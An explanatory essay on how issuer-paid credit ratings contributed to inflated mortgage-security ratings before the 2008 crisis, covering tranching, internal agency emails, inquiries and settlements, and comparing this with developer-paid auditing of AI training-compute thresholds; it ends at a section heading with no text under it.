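# Issuer-paid credit ratings in the 2008 crisis and the case for and against developer-paid compute auditors

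## Credit ratings, mortgage securities and compute thresholds

A credit rating agency is a firm that publishes graded opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The best grade is AAA. Three American agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. Since the 1970s, most of their income has come from the companies and banks whose bonds they grade, an arrangement economists call issuer-pays. Under the older investor-pays arrangement, buyers of bonds subscribed to the ratings. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave AAA ratings to many securities built from risky American home loans. When those securities failed, critics put much of the blame on issuer-pays, arguing that agencies that depend on sellers for their income will give sellers the ratings they want.

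Regulators of artificial intelligence may face a similar problem. Laws in Europe and in several American states place extra duties on developers whose AI models took more than a certain amount of computation to train. If outside auditors certify how much computation a model took, and developers choose and pay those auditors, the auditors could come under pressure to find a low number. The seriousness of this risk depends partly on how much the payment arrangement explains the failure of the mortgage ratings. Judging that requires some understanding of the securities the agencies rated, because they were fragile in ways unrelated to fees.

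### What a rating is

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003), prepared for Congress, defines a credit rating as an agency's opinion, on a specific date, of the creditworthiness of a company, security or obligation. The S&P and Fitch scales run from AAA down through AA, A and BBB ("investment grade"), then through BB, B and the various Cs ("speculative"). Moody's uses slightly different lettering. A committee of analysts decides each rating by majority vote, working largely from information that the issuer supplies and the agencies generally do not audit.

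The grades near the top of the scale differ only slightly in default risk. Fitch's historical figures put the chance that a corporate bond defaults within ten years at 0.19% for AAA, 3.74% for BBB and 13.53% for BB. The investment-grade range contains ten grades, counting pluses and minuses, yet yearly default rates across it run only from 0.02% to 0.75%. To grade a security correctly in that range, an analyst has to estimate a small probability very precisely. The agencies had decades of records for ordinary companies but much less for mortgage securities, which also required an estimate that corporate ratings had never needed.

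### How risky loans became AAA securities

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people who don't meet the credit standards of the government-sponsored mortgage agencies. Lenders made $96.8 billion of these loans in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006. Most of the 2006 loans went into securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), the official US inquiry into the causes of the crisis.

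Banks pooled the loans, often several thousand at a time, and sold bonds against the pool. The bonds are called mortgage-backed securities because homeowners' monthly payments repay them. If each bond had carried an equal share of the pool, each would have been as risky as the average loan, and nobody would have rated it AAA. The banks therefore divided the claims on the pool into tranches, slices that take losses in a fixed order. The lowest tranche takes losses first, and each higher tranche takes losses only after all those below it have lost their full value.

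*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) shows the effect of tranching with a pool of two loans. Each loan pays back either $1 or nothing, with a 10% chance of paying nothing. A bank issues two tranches of $1 each against the pool. The junior tranche fails if either loan fails, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the loan failures are independent, the senior tranche fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the junior with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. Tranching leaves the expected loss on the pool unchanged at 20 cents, with 1 cent in the senior tranche and 19 cents in the junior. But a cautious investor who would have refused the loans themselves may now buy the senior tranche, which is half the pool. With a third loan and a third tranche, and failures still independent, two-thirds of the money is in tranches that are safer than the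 underlying loans, and the most senior tranche has a one in a thousand chance of failing.

This calculation assumes that the loans default independently. If they always default together, because the same slump hits both borrowers, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time and its seniority gives its owner no protection. More generally, if each loan defaults with probability *p* and the correlation between defaults is ρ, the chance that both default is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). A correlation of 0.2 already raises the senior tranche's risk from 1% to 2.8%. An agency could rate one company's bond without considering what happened to other companies, but to rate a tranche it had to estimate a new quantity, the correlation between defaults.

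### CDOs, or the same step again

The top tranches sold well, but the lower ones were harder to sell. According to *The CDO Machine* (2011), a chapter of the FCIC's final report, Wall Street responded by creating a buyer for them. "So we created the investor," a Credit Suisse banker told a conference of colleagues. Bankers bought tranches rated BBB or A from many mortgage-backed securities, pooled them, and cut the pool into new tranches, forming a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). A single CDO could hold pieces of as many as 200 mortgage-backed securities (Lynch, 2009, *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*). The agencies rated most of the new tranches AAA. Within a few years CDOs were buying nearly all of the BBB tranches on the market, and some were buying pieces of other CDOs.

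The two-loan pool shows why anyone thought this would work. An issuer can combine the junior tranche, which has a 19% chance of failure, with an identical junior tranche from a second pool, then divide the pair into a new junior and a new senior tranche. The new senior tranche fails only if both old junior tranches fail. If all four loans are independent, the chance of that is 0.19 × 0.19, or about 3.6%. The old junior tranches were each nearly twice as likely to fail as one of the original loans, but the new senior tranche is just over a third as likely to fail as one of those loans.

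The new senior's risk is also much easier to misjudge. If each loan's true chance of default is 20% instead of 10%, each of the old juniors fails 36% of the time and the new senior fails about 13% of the time, well over three times the estimate. If all four loans fail together, the new senior is as risky as a single loan.

Coval and colleagues tested the point on a more realistic scale. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each, in which every bond had a 5% chance of default over five years and the default correlation within each pool was 0.2. The lowest tranche of each pool took the first 6% of losses and a middle tranche took the next 6%. The top tranche, 88% of the money, came out as AAA, and the middle one just reached investment grade. They then built a CDO from the 40 middle tranches, and everything in it above the first 6% also came out as AAA. Doubling the bonds' default risk cut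 the expected payoff of the original AAA tranches by only 0.01%. The same change halved the expected payoff of the CDO's middle tranche, also AAA, and dropped it below the lowest rating on the scale. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 lowered that tranche's rating from AAA to C.

Mortgage CDOs were of this second, fragile kind, because the mortgage securities inside them were already tranches. The bankers and the agencies had expected sound loans in some regions to offset losses in others, but the pools overlapped heavily in where and when their loans were made, and house prices fell across the country at once. An index of twenty BBB subprime securities from early 2007 fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs in 2007, and the agencies later cut 27 of them to speculative grade ("junk").

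The collapse of an AAA rating is not by itself evidence that money influenced it. An analyst indifferent to fees who underestimated the correlation between defaults would have produced the same ratings and the same losses. But the mathematics is a weak defence of the agencies. Large-scale subprime lending was recent and default records were short, so the agencies had to choose numbers that outsiders could not readily check, and a small change in those numbers could turn an unsaleable tranche into an AAA one. The agencies also had a large financial stake in rating these securities. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured finance, the general name for these pooled and tranched securities, and 32% from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds.

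### Why the sellers came to pay

John Moody began publishing bond ratings in 1909, and for about sixty years the agencies sold them to investors in printed manuals. The business was small. A 1974 report, cited in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (Smith and Wright, 2021), puts Moody's entire staff between 1920 and 1935 at no more than four people. In October 1970, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Moody's would start charging companies to rate their bonds. By the mid-1970s, the largest agencies all charged issuers.

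Historians' explanations for why the agencies began charging issuers are more conjecture than proof. The economist Lawrence White, writing in 2007 for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, puts the photocopier first. Cheap copying let any number of investors use one subscriber's manual without paying, and the agencies feared for their sales. White's second reason is the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway in 1970. Large American companies had rarely defaulted in the preceding decades, and after the shock investors looked harder at who was creditworthy, which made issuers more willing to pay for a rating. His third suggestion is that the agencies belatedly noticed that government rules had given them captive customers. The SEC gave a compatible explanation in 2003, saying that the agencies had found it difficult to keep ratings from non-subscribers and that the market wanted fuller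 analysis, which cost more to produce. The growth in staff is consistent with the demand for fuller analysis. By 1995 S&P employed 800 analysts and Moody's 560.

The copying problem would also face anyone who tried to return to investor-paid ratings. *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2017) treats it as the classic weakness of investor-pays, because a rating moves a bond's price, which everyone can see, so investors who did not pay for the rating benefit too. The paper adds that an agency that lives on subscriptions gains by keeping what it knows out of market prices for as long as it can, since information already in the price is worth little to a subscriber. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) and its model find investor-pays efficient if the agency can make every user pay; otherwise, the agency produces too little information.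 The agencies therefore had commercial reasons for switching to issuer-pays that did not require a corrupt motive.

The conflict of interest was plain from the beginning. By 2002 about 90% of revenue at Moody's and at Fitch came from issuers, and the fee rose with the size of the issue. The SEC acknowledged that this might tempt an agency to rate generously. Most of the witnesses at its hearings that year thought the risk was manageable, and the agencies pointed out that no single issuer mattered much to them. At S&P, none accounted for more than about 2% of ratings revenue. But the SEC noted in a footnote to its report that a few large firms underwrote a large percentage of bond offerings and might use the promise of future business as leverage.

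### Why the buyers needed ratings

An issuer will pay well for a high rating if buyers need one, and by the 2000s many did. The first important rule dates from 1936, when the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, barred banks from buying bonds unless "recognized rating manuals" listed them as investment grade. In 1975 the SEC extended the idea to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients and for themselves. Broker-dealers must hold a cushion of capital, and they have to mark down the securities they own when calculating it. The SEC allowed a smaller markdown on bonds with an investment-grade rating from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". At first only Moody's, S&P and Fitch had this status. Other agencies later gained it, but they all merged with or sold themselves to competitors, and by early 2003 only the original three were left.

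Smith and Wright went through the SEC's archives to find out how the 1975 rule came about. The SEC's first draft did not mention rating agencies. Firms close to the New York Stock Exchange, which had long used ratings in its own capital rules, proposed them during the public consultation. Inside the SEC, staff argued over whether it was wise to endorse agencies that took their fees from issuers, and some would have preferred to rely on market prices. The SEC went ahead, and other lawmakers and regulators borrowed the phrase:

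| Who or what | What the rule required, as of 2003 |
|---|---|
| Money market funds | Short-term debt in the two highest rating categories, or unrated debt of similar quality |
| Insurers in California | For certain investments, one of the three highest categories |
| "Mortgage related securities" under a 1984 federal law | One of the two highest categories, from at least one recognised agency |
| Corporate debt under federal deposit-insurance law | One of the four highest categories, to count as investment grade |

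None of these rules specifically required AAA. Demand for AAA came more from private mandates, the investment policies and by-laws that committed pension funds, insurers and mutual funds to minimum ratings. Using the same letter grades for mortgage securities and company bonds also added to demand, because funds could buy the new securities under their existing policies. According to Coval and colleagues, about 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with fewer than 1% of corporate issues.

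Legal scholars describe the agencies' position as a "regulatory license". A rating brought its buyer regulatory benefits whether or not the buyer thought it accurate, so an agency could keep selling ratings even as their quality declined. This is a second explanation for bad ratings, separate from the issuer-pays model, though the two can reinforce each other. An issuer that wants a rating for the legal permission it carries has less reason to care which agency is the most careful.

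### Training compute and the laws that count it

AI law also attaches legal consequences to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion such operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 chips a week, and 10^26 would take ten times as many chips. Real training runs reach only part of a chip's top speed, which is one of several reasons why multiplying chips by days isn't enough to calculate the true figure.

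Legislators adopted compute thresholds because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if they are misused or malfunction. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Heim and Koessler, who favour the thresholds, call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

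The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

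American law uses a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 operations. It first appeared in an executive order of October 2023 that required companies to tell the federal government about any model above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but some states use the same threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers who have trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. They must publish a report on each new model of that size when they release it, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish, and follow, a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same threshold and broadly similar duties, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois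 has also adopted the threshold.

### Opposite wishes

Issuers of mortgage securities wanted high ratings. A developer whose model is close to a compute threshold would want a low compute figure, to avoid the duties that apply above the threshold. Under developer-paid auditing, as with issuer-paid ratings, the party with a stake in the result chooses and pays the assessor.

Developers should have less incentive than bond issuers to seek a favorable result in one respect. Every step up the rating scale was worth something to an issuer, but a compute threshold is a single line, so a developer ten times over it gains nothing from having its count understated by a fifth. However, companies behind the leaders keep reaching the European or American threshold, where a small undercount could matter. Heim and Koessler put the growth in the compute of notable training runs at about fourfold a year,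 and at that rate a developer would go from the European threshold to the American one in about twenty months.

Compute audits also differ from credit ratings in what they assess. A rating is a forecast, so an agency that gets it wrong can blame bad luck, whereas training compute is a fact about the past. Sangiorgi and Spatt similarly distinguish rating agencies, which evaluate future risks, from financial auditors, who confirm what has already happened and so have little room to disagree. By that reasoning, compute auditors should be harder to pressure than the agencies were. How much harder depends on how firm the counting rules are, and there was no standard method when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024. They also describe compute as difficult to circumvent, because a developer who uses less of it will usually end up with a weaker model. That argument applies to developers who actually train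 with less compute, but not to those who underreport how much they used.

Developers currently count their own operations, and no firm is publicly known to earn a fee for certifying the total. Heim and Koessler suggest that the companies that rent out chips could verify a developer's usage without exposing its trade secrets. Those companies hold independent records, but they also earn their money from the developer.

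## What internal documents and court findings show about the mortgage ratings

Three official inquiries examined the rating agencies' internal documents after the crash. SEC staff examined Moody's, S&P and Fitch and published a summary in July 2008. The FCIC's January 2011 report included a case study of Moody's. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* in April 2011. That report quotes at length from emails written at Moody's and S&P.

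The inquiries differ on whether money changed the ratings. The SEC staff found that people involved in rating securities also discussed fees and market share. But they found no evidence that these concerns had affected methods or models, according to The D&O Diary (2008), a blog on the legal liability of company directors. Senate investigators later published emails in which S&P managers discussed changing their criteria because they were losing deals. Those emails are stronger evidence than the SEC staff's failure to find such an effect. But they concern particular deals in particular months, and thousands of ratings failed.

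### How many AAA ratings failed

Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to FCIC figures repeated in Transcend's *The Last Mystery of the Financial Crisis*. It rated 9,029 of them in 2006 alone, and the FCIC's chairman, Phil Angelides, called the firm "a Triple-A factory", as Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010) reported. Moody's later cut 83% of the top ratings it gave in 2006. The totals are so large because each tranche is rated separately, so one pool of loans can produce several AAA securities.

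Some downgraded securities stayed above junk status. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used data from BlackRock Solutions, a financial analytics firm, to calculate the share of original AAA securities that had fallen to junk by February 2010. Alt-A loans, in the middle column, required little or no proof of the borrower's income.

| Year of issue | Prime, fixed rate | Alt-A, fixed rate | Subprime |
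|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| 2005 | 39% | 73% | 53% |
| 2006 | 81% | 96% | 93% |
| 2007 | 92% | 98% | 91% |

These figures measure how far the agencies later revised their ratings, not how much investors lost. They are also hard to explain by issuer payment alone. Issuers paid the agencies in the same way in 2004 and 2006, yet the share of subprime AAA securities later downgraded to junk rose from 11% for those issued in 2004 to 93% for those issued in 2006. AAA securities issued in 2007 and backed by prime loans, which went to borrowers with good credit, did no better than subprime ones from the same year. The obvious reason for the difference between years is house prices, which peaked in 2006. People who borrowed in 2004 had about two years to refinance or sell at a profit, while people who borrowed in 2006 had almost no time. Lenders also lowered their standards over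 this period, and the agencies may have lowered theirs.

Nearly 10% of subprime loans were already delinquent in January 2007, but both agencies kept issuing AAA ratings for another six months. In the first week of July, S&P issued more than 1,500 new ratings on mortgage securities, almost as many as in an average month that spring. On 10 July, it put 612 subprime securities on watch for a downgrade, and Moody's downgraded 399 the same day. Senate investigators asked whether the agencies had rushed out the last ratings to collect the fees. Neither firm produced documents explaining the timing, so the suspicion remains unproven.

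### What a rating earned

S&P's list prices were $40,000 to $135,000 for rating the tranches of a mortgage-backed security and $30,000 to $750,000 for a CDO. Monitoring the rating afterwards cost the issuer another $5,000 to $50,000. Between 2002 and 2006, the number of mortgage pools S&P rated each year rose from about 700 to more than 1,600, and the number of mortgage-related CDOs rose from 34 to more than 340. Using S&P's submissions to the SEC, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that S&P's revenue from the two rose from $64 million to $265 million. Moody's revenue from these ratings rose from $61 million to $260 million, but its 2002 figure leaves out CDOs, which exaggerates the growth.

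An agency normally earned its full fee only if it issued a rating, though some contracts provided a smaller break-up fee for work on abandoned deals. The full fee was therefore contingent on a result the client wanted. This allowed the investment bank that designed the security, known as the arranger, to pressure agencies by asking several for a preliminary view and hiring whichever demanded the least protection for the AAA tranches. Moody's chief credit officer told Senate investigators that this practice, called rating shopping, was commonplace before 2008.

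In May 2004, S&P lost a deal to Moody's because it wanted a loss cushion at least 10% larger than Moody's did. Six S&P analysts had worked through a Japanese holiday week on the deal, a mortgage security for the bank Mizuho. One employee wrote to colleagues that S&P could not win the deal back but needed to address the difference before the next ones.

### Market share

Most mortgage securities carried ratings from at least two agencies, so Moody's and S&P could each expect to rate nearly all of them, and managers treated every missed deal as a loss to explain. In 2003 Brian Clarkson, who later became Moody's president, emailed a review of a senior manager's year. The manager's derivatives team had rated 96% of its market against a target of 95%. The commercial mortgage team had met its 75% target, but its share had fallen from 84% the year before, mainly because competitors had relaxed their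 standards to win business. Clarkson covered revenue and market share in detail and did not mention whether the ratings were accurate.

Eric Kolchinsky, who managed the Moody's business that rated subprime CDOs, testified that managers understood they would lose their jobs if they lost market share. Moody's was still tracking market share in October 2007, when it was downgrading CDOs every day. That month, the managers of the CDO group received an email saying that their share of deals had slipped from more than 98% to 94% and asking whether this was a reason for concern.

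Emails from S&P come closer than the targets alone to proving that anyone changed a rating for commercial reasons. In August 2004, three months after the Mizuho deal, a manager arranged a meeting to discuss adjusting the criteria for CDOs of real-estate assets because of "the ongoing threat of losing deals". In March 2005 Frank Parisi, a director in S&P's mortgage research group, complained that the firm could have released a new version of its mortgage model months earlier if it had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt - A numbers to preserve market share". A month later he warned that bending criteria to win deals put the whole S&P franchise at risk.

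Parisi's first email is about as direct as evidence of this kind gets. Two years before the crash, someone who knew the model linked a change in its numbers to the desire to win business. The email is much less useful for measuring the damage, because it does not include the size of the adjustment or the number of ratings affected.

Moody's chief credit officer gave a more mixed account in an internal memorandum of October 2007. The officer argued that agencies should compete first on the quality of their ratings and then on price and service, but that quality was turning out to matter least because issuers wanted high ratings and investors did not want downgrades. The officer also acknowledged that bankers' arguments sometimes improved an analyst's judgement and sometimes made it worse. Analysts rating a new and complicated security have good reason to listen to the people who built it,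 and an outsider reading the emails years later cannot always tell whether bankers persuaded an analyst or pressured one.

### How bankers pressed the analysts

Some of the pressure was explicit. In 2006 a UBS banker heard that S&P was preparing a stricter method that might put its ratings five notches below Moody's, and warned an S&P manager that UBS might have to produce "moodyfitch only cdos". S&P's Thomas Warrack told a colleague that the new model was more conservative, but that S&P had not meant to lose a significant number of deals because of it.

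Bankers also used deadlines, often bringing the agency a security they had already begun to market, so that a late objection threatened a sale in progress. A Citigroup banker told S&P in February 2006 that the bank would happily comply with a new CDO model if its deal passed, and would ask for an exception if it failed. When a Goldman Sachs banker objected to S&P's treatment of a CDO called Abacus 2006-12, the S&P director replied that the bank wanted a significant departure from the criteria, but suggested setting the issue aside for this deal and addressing it in later ones. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found similar one-off exceptions at Moody's. Such exceptions were hard to confine to one deal. Richard Michalek, a Moody's analyst, wrote in 2006 that Credit Suisse was taking advantage of light reviews and using earlier concessions as precedents.

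Banks could also ask for a different analyst. Michalek testified that Credit Suisse First Boston and Merrill Lynch had both asked Moody's to take him off their deals, and that a team leader at Goldman Sachs later made the same request while praising his thoroughness. Michalek's former superior confirmed the account, and Yuri Yoshizawa, who ran the derivatives group, confirmed it in part. She agreed that she had removed analysts from certain banks' deals, but said she had done it to protect the analysts from abusive bankers. When asked, she could not recall ever banning the banker instead. Whatever her motive, an analyst at Moody's could see that a demanding review might get them taken off a bank's deals.

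The evidence that agencies sold ratings outright is weaker. In June 2007 Merrill Lynch wanted a rating for a CDO, Belden Point, and Moody's asked for a higher fee than usual because the deal was complex. Merrill Lynch agreed, on the assumption that Moody's would help it find "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's accepted the fee but replied that its analysis should be independent of any discussion of fees. The exchange was, as the Senate investigators say, an attempt by the bank to link the fee to the ratings, but Moody's refused in writing, and the investigators describe only this one occasion.

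The record also includes deals on which the agencies held out. S&P lost the Mizuho deal because it stuck to its criteria. In April 2007 SunTrust Bank protested that Moody's had sharply raised its estimate of losses on a deal while the other agencies had lowered theirs. People investigating failed ratings have little reason to look for such deals, and nobody has counted how often the analysts prevailed.

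### One CDO from start to finish

Several of these pressures acted together in the rating of Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, a CDO that UBS arranged and wanted to close in about ten days. On 30 March 2007 an S&P analyst reported that the UBS banker, James Yao, had refused for the third time to model the cash flows as the contract and S&P's criteria required, and had accused the analyst of jeopardising the deal. A manager warned that UBS showed little interest in working with S&P. A senior director saw no reason to tolerate this and added, "Deals likely not to perform."

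The analysts used a cash-flow model to test whether incoming payments could cover what each tranche was owed. The lowest rated tranche, which was meant to receive BBB, failed by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). One analyst wrote that a colleague had tried many ways to get it to pass. The next day the analyst reported that they had found a mistake that had made the model harsher than necessary, and that the tranche now passed.

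On 10 April S&P rated eight of the nine tranches investment grade, including the top three at AAA. Moody's gave similar ratings. By October Moody's had cut all but one of the tranches to junk. The CDO went into liquidation in 2008, leaving its AAA securities worthless.

The mistake may have been real, but the analysts found it because they were looking for reasons to pass the deal. Analysts who search only for errors that hurt the client will produce ratings that are too high, even if every correction is right. This correction probably mattered little to investors in the top tranches. The model had much larger errors, since it put the deal within a hundredth of a percentage point of passing months before the deal collapsed.

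### Models that arrived late

Those larger reasons were the data and the assumed correlation between defaults. Until December 2006, Moody's analysts rated each new subprime pool by comparing it with subprime pools they had already rated, rather than using the firm's mortgage model. The firm generally bought no new loan data for its models from 2002 to 2006, and in any case most subprime records dated from years of rising house prices. A former Moody's managing director compared the method to using a century of Antarctic weather to forecast the weather in Hawaii.

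S&P bought records of about 640,000 loans in 2002 and 2.9 million more in 2005, but neither purchase led to a better model before 2006. Its researchers derived an equation from the 2002 data that predicted fewer defaults on adjustable-rate loans than on fixed-rate ones. S&P found this implausible and left it out of the model. S&P told the Senate that it had worked hard on the data. Frank Raiter, who ran its mortgage ratings until 2005, disagreed. He testified that analysts had developed better methods but management would not pay to put them into use. S&P already rated 92% or more of the market, and a better model would not have increased its revenue.

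According to Raiter, S&P neglected its model because its market position was secure, which differs from the usual complaint that competition drove standards down. Paying the agency differently might not have fixed this, since a dominant agency funded by subscriptions could also have saved money on research.

The worst single error may have been in S&P's CDO model. Richard Gugliada, who had run the CDO group, told the Senate investigators that the model put the chance of correlated defaults at 30 out of 100 for corporate bonds and 40 out of 100 for mortgage securities. In hindsight, he thought the second number should have been 80 or 90. A simulation by Coval and colleagues, which may have used a different measure, showed how sensitive CDO ratings are to this kind of number. An error that large could have made the ratings badly wrong even without bankers' influence, and Gugliada did not attribute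 it to bankers.

Commercial motives are easier to see in what the agencies did once they had better models. S&P had a stricter version of its CDO model ready in the summer of 2005 but took more than a year to introduce it, largely because managers could not decide what to do about the CDOs it had already rated. In July 2006 S&P began to require about 40% more protection against losses on subprime securities, and Moody's began to require about 30% more. Both applied the new standard only to new securities. An investor could then buy two AAA securities backed by the same kind of loans, one of them rated under a much stricter standard than the other.

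The agencies told the Senate investigators that they had not retested old securities because borrowers' actual payments were a better guide than a statistical model. That reasoning suits loans with a long record, but many of these loans were less than a year old and had not yet been through an interest rate increase or a falling market. In October 2005, an S&P manager had instead cited too few staff, a lack of suitable models for many of the older deals, and the disruption that mass rating changes would cause. Several S&P managers and analysts confirmed in interviews that the real reasons were the staff shortage and fear of disruption. Disruption would have upset both the banks that brought S&P its business and investors, who dislike having their holdings marked down. Switching to investor-paid ratings would have removed only the pressure from the banks.

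### Too few people

The agencies' workload grew faster than their staff. According to a Moody's analyst, seven lawyers in the CDO group handled 40 to 60 transactions a year in 1999, and about twelve handled more than 600 in 2006. The number of deals per lawyer rose from at most nine to about fifty. SEC staff noticed the same problem in 2008. Two of the agencies had not increased their CDO staff in line with the number of deals, and internal documents showed that two had issued ratings with questions still open, as the trade magazine Risk reported in *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*. Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told senators that the firm could not fill its vacancies fast enough. The three large agencies' operating margins averaged 53% between 2000 and 2007, so they could have afforded to offer higher salaries or turn some work away.

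Monitoring of existing ratings suffered most. Moody's had 26 professionals watching more than 13,000 rated CDO securities, about 500 each. At S&P, Ernestine Warner was responsible for monitoring 5,900 mortgage transactions in the spring of 2006, and she repeatedly wrote to colleagues that her group was falling behind. In February 2007 a colleague who thought the ratings would not hold through the year asked her to consider earlier downgrades. Warner replied that the group lacked the people even for its existing work. That April S&P calculated that the team was seven people short. Seven salaries were trivial compared with the revenue from new ratings, but issuers had already agreed to pay for monitoring and would not pay more for a downgrade. S&P also had almost half of the monitoring staff help with new ratings.

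Peter D'Erchia, who oversaw monitoring for all of S&P's structured finance, told Senate investigators that he had argued for more subprime downgrades from late 2006 and that his superior, Joanne Rose, had disagreed. He then received a poor performance review, which he attributed to the dispute, and in 2008 he lost his post in what S&P described as a staff reduction.

### Whether anyone could have known

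The agencies' main defence is that they made the same mistake as everyone else. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's October 2008 hearing, *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*, that "virtually no one" had anticipated what was happening. McDaniel of Moody's argued in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel* that the subprime loans of 2006 had at first performed much like similar loans in the recession of 2000 and 2001, and that the AAA securities had enough protection to withstand losses on that scale. By his account, the securities failed because the economy then deteriorated more than the firm had expected.

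Evidence from the time suggests that the rating agencies believed their ratings. In 2004 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, thought a nationwide plunge in house prices unlikely. S&P simulated a housing downturn in September 2005 and reported that only the lowest rated securities would default. Publishing that test would have been a strange risk if S&P had known its AAA ratings were false. The share prices of Moody's and of S&P's parent company also both fell by nearly 70% between January 2007 and January 2009, a loss the owners would have had reason to prevent if they had foreseen the error.

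The agencies' own warnings are evidence against this. Moody's had published notes about rising mortgage risk since July 2003. In September 2006 an S&P employee relayed the monitoring group's estimate that losses on some loans were between the high 40s and 50%, and wondered whether the figure was too explosive to publish. Other S&P emails from that year described rampant fraud in appraisals and lending. Many of them came from the group that assessed mortgage servicers, the companies that collect borrowers' payments, so they show that some S&P employees saw trouble but do not prove that the people voting on ratings shared the alarm. An agency could also expect more defaults and still believe that the AAA tranches were safe, because the securities were designed to protect those tranches from defaults.

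Insiders who blamed the agencies also disagreed about the cause. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, testified at the same House hearing as Sharma. Risk reported in *Rating agencies "sold their souls"* that Fons assigned "a large part of the blame" to the conflicts of interest in the issuer-pays model. He testified that agencies had joined in rating shopping to protect their market share, and that banks found it easy to play one agency off against another. However, in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, Raiter (2010) listed several causes and put the SEC's lack of oversight first. The FCIC blamed pressure from paying clients together with bad models, thin resources and weak public supervision. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called the payment system "one significant cause" and listed many others, including laws that made many investors buy investment-grade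 securities.

None of these inquiries estimated how much of the total rating error came from fees, and their evidence would not have allowed it. An email can show what its writer knew or wanted on a given day, and sometimes what the firm did next. An investigator would also need to know what rating the same analysts, using the same poor data, would have given if no client had been paying. Economists have tried to estimate this from large samples of ratings. A Moody's managing director described the same difficulty anonymously in September 2007, writing that the firm's errors made it look incompetent, or as though it had "sold our soul to the devil for revenue", or a bit of both.

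### The settlements

The US government sued S&P in 2013, and 19 states and the District of Columbia also brought suits. On 3 February 2015 the Justice Department announced that S&P and its parent company, McGraw Hill Financial, would pay $1.375 billion to end the cases. Half went to the federal government and half to the states and the District, according to Fortune (2015). McGraw Hill Financial (2015) said the settlement covered ratings from 2004 to 2007.

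As part of the settlement, S&P signed a statement of facts acknowledging that business concerns had affected decisions about its rating models and that it had kept issuing and maintaining high ratings as awareness of the problems grew. S&P did not concede that any of this broke the law, and the settlement contains no finding of a violation. *DOJ and State AGs Announce Settlement with Credit Rating Agency* (2015), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes S&P as neither admitting nor denying the government's allegations. The acknowledgement still matters more than the usual settlement language because S&P had told investors for years that commercial interests did not influence its ratings.

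Moody's settled in January 2017 for almost $864 million, with $437.5 million going to the Justice Department and the rest to 21 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's acknowledged that it had applied a more lenient standard to some mortgage securities than the one it published, and had not told the public. It too admitted no liability. Both cases ended before trial, so no American judge tested the evidence or decided how much the fees had influenced the ratings.

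### The Rembrandt notes

An Australian court examined one AAA rating in detail. In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN Amro created the Rembrandt notes, which S&P rated AAA and local councils in New South Wales bought. The notes were constant proportion debt obligations, which use borrowed money to bet on the creditworthiness of large companies and raise the bet after losses to try to win the money back. They contained no mortgages. The councils lost most of their investment and sued S&P, ABN Amro and the firm that sold them the notes.

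Much of the case concerned the figure S&P's model used for volatility, the size of swings in the market price of insuring companies' debts. The notes made or lost money as that price moved, and because they increased their bets after losses, wide swings made them much more likely to run out of money. ABN Amro supplied a figure of 15%, which S&P used without working out its own. The court found that the historical figure was about 28%. With volatility that high, the notes did not qualify for AAA.

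Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court ruled in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services* (2012) that no reasonably competent agency could have rated the notes AAA and that S&P's rating was negligent and misleading. The Full Federal Court upheld the findings against S&P in 2014.

The judgment identifies a specific error and its effect on the rating, which the American emails do not. It does not establish that S&P accepted the bank's number to earn the fee, since negligence requires no such motive. But S&P could have calculated the number from historical market prices instead of taking it from the bank whose product it was rating.

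## Economic models of a rating paid for by the issuer

Economists also model the effect of issuer payment. They specify who pays, what the agency knows and how much the buyers understand, and then work out which rating earns the agency the most. Such a model can identify the conditions under which a profit-seeking agency would inflate ratings, but it is not evidence that Moody's or S&P did so. The main models from the years after the crash differ about those conditions, and in one of them the published ratings are too high even though every agency is honest.

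### The fee against the reputation

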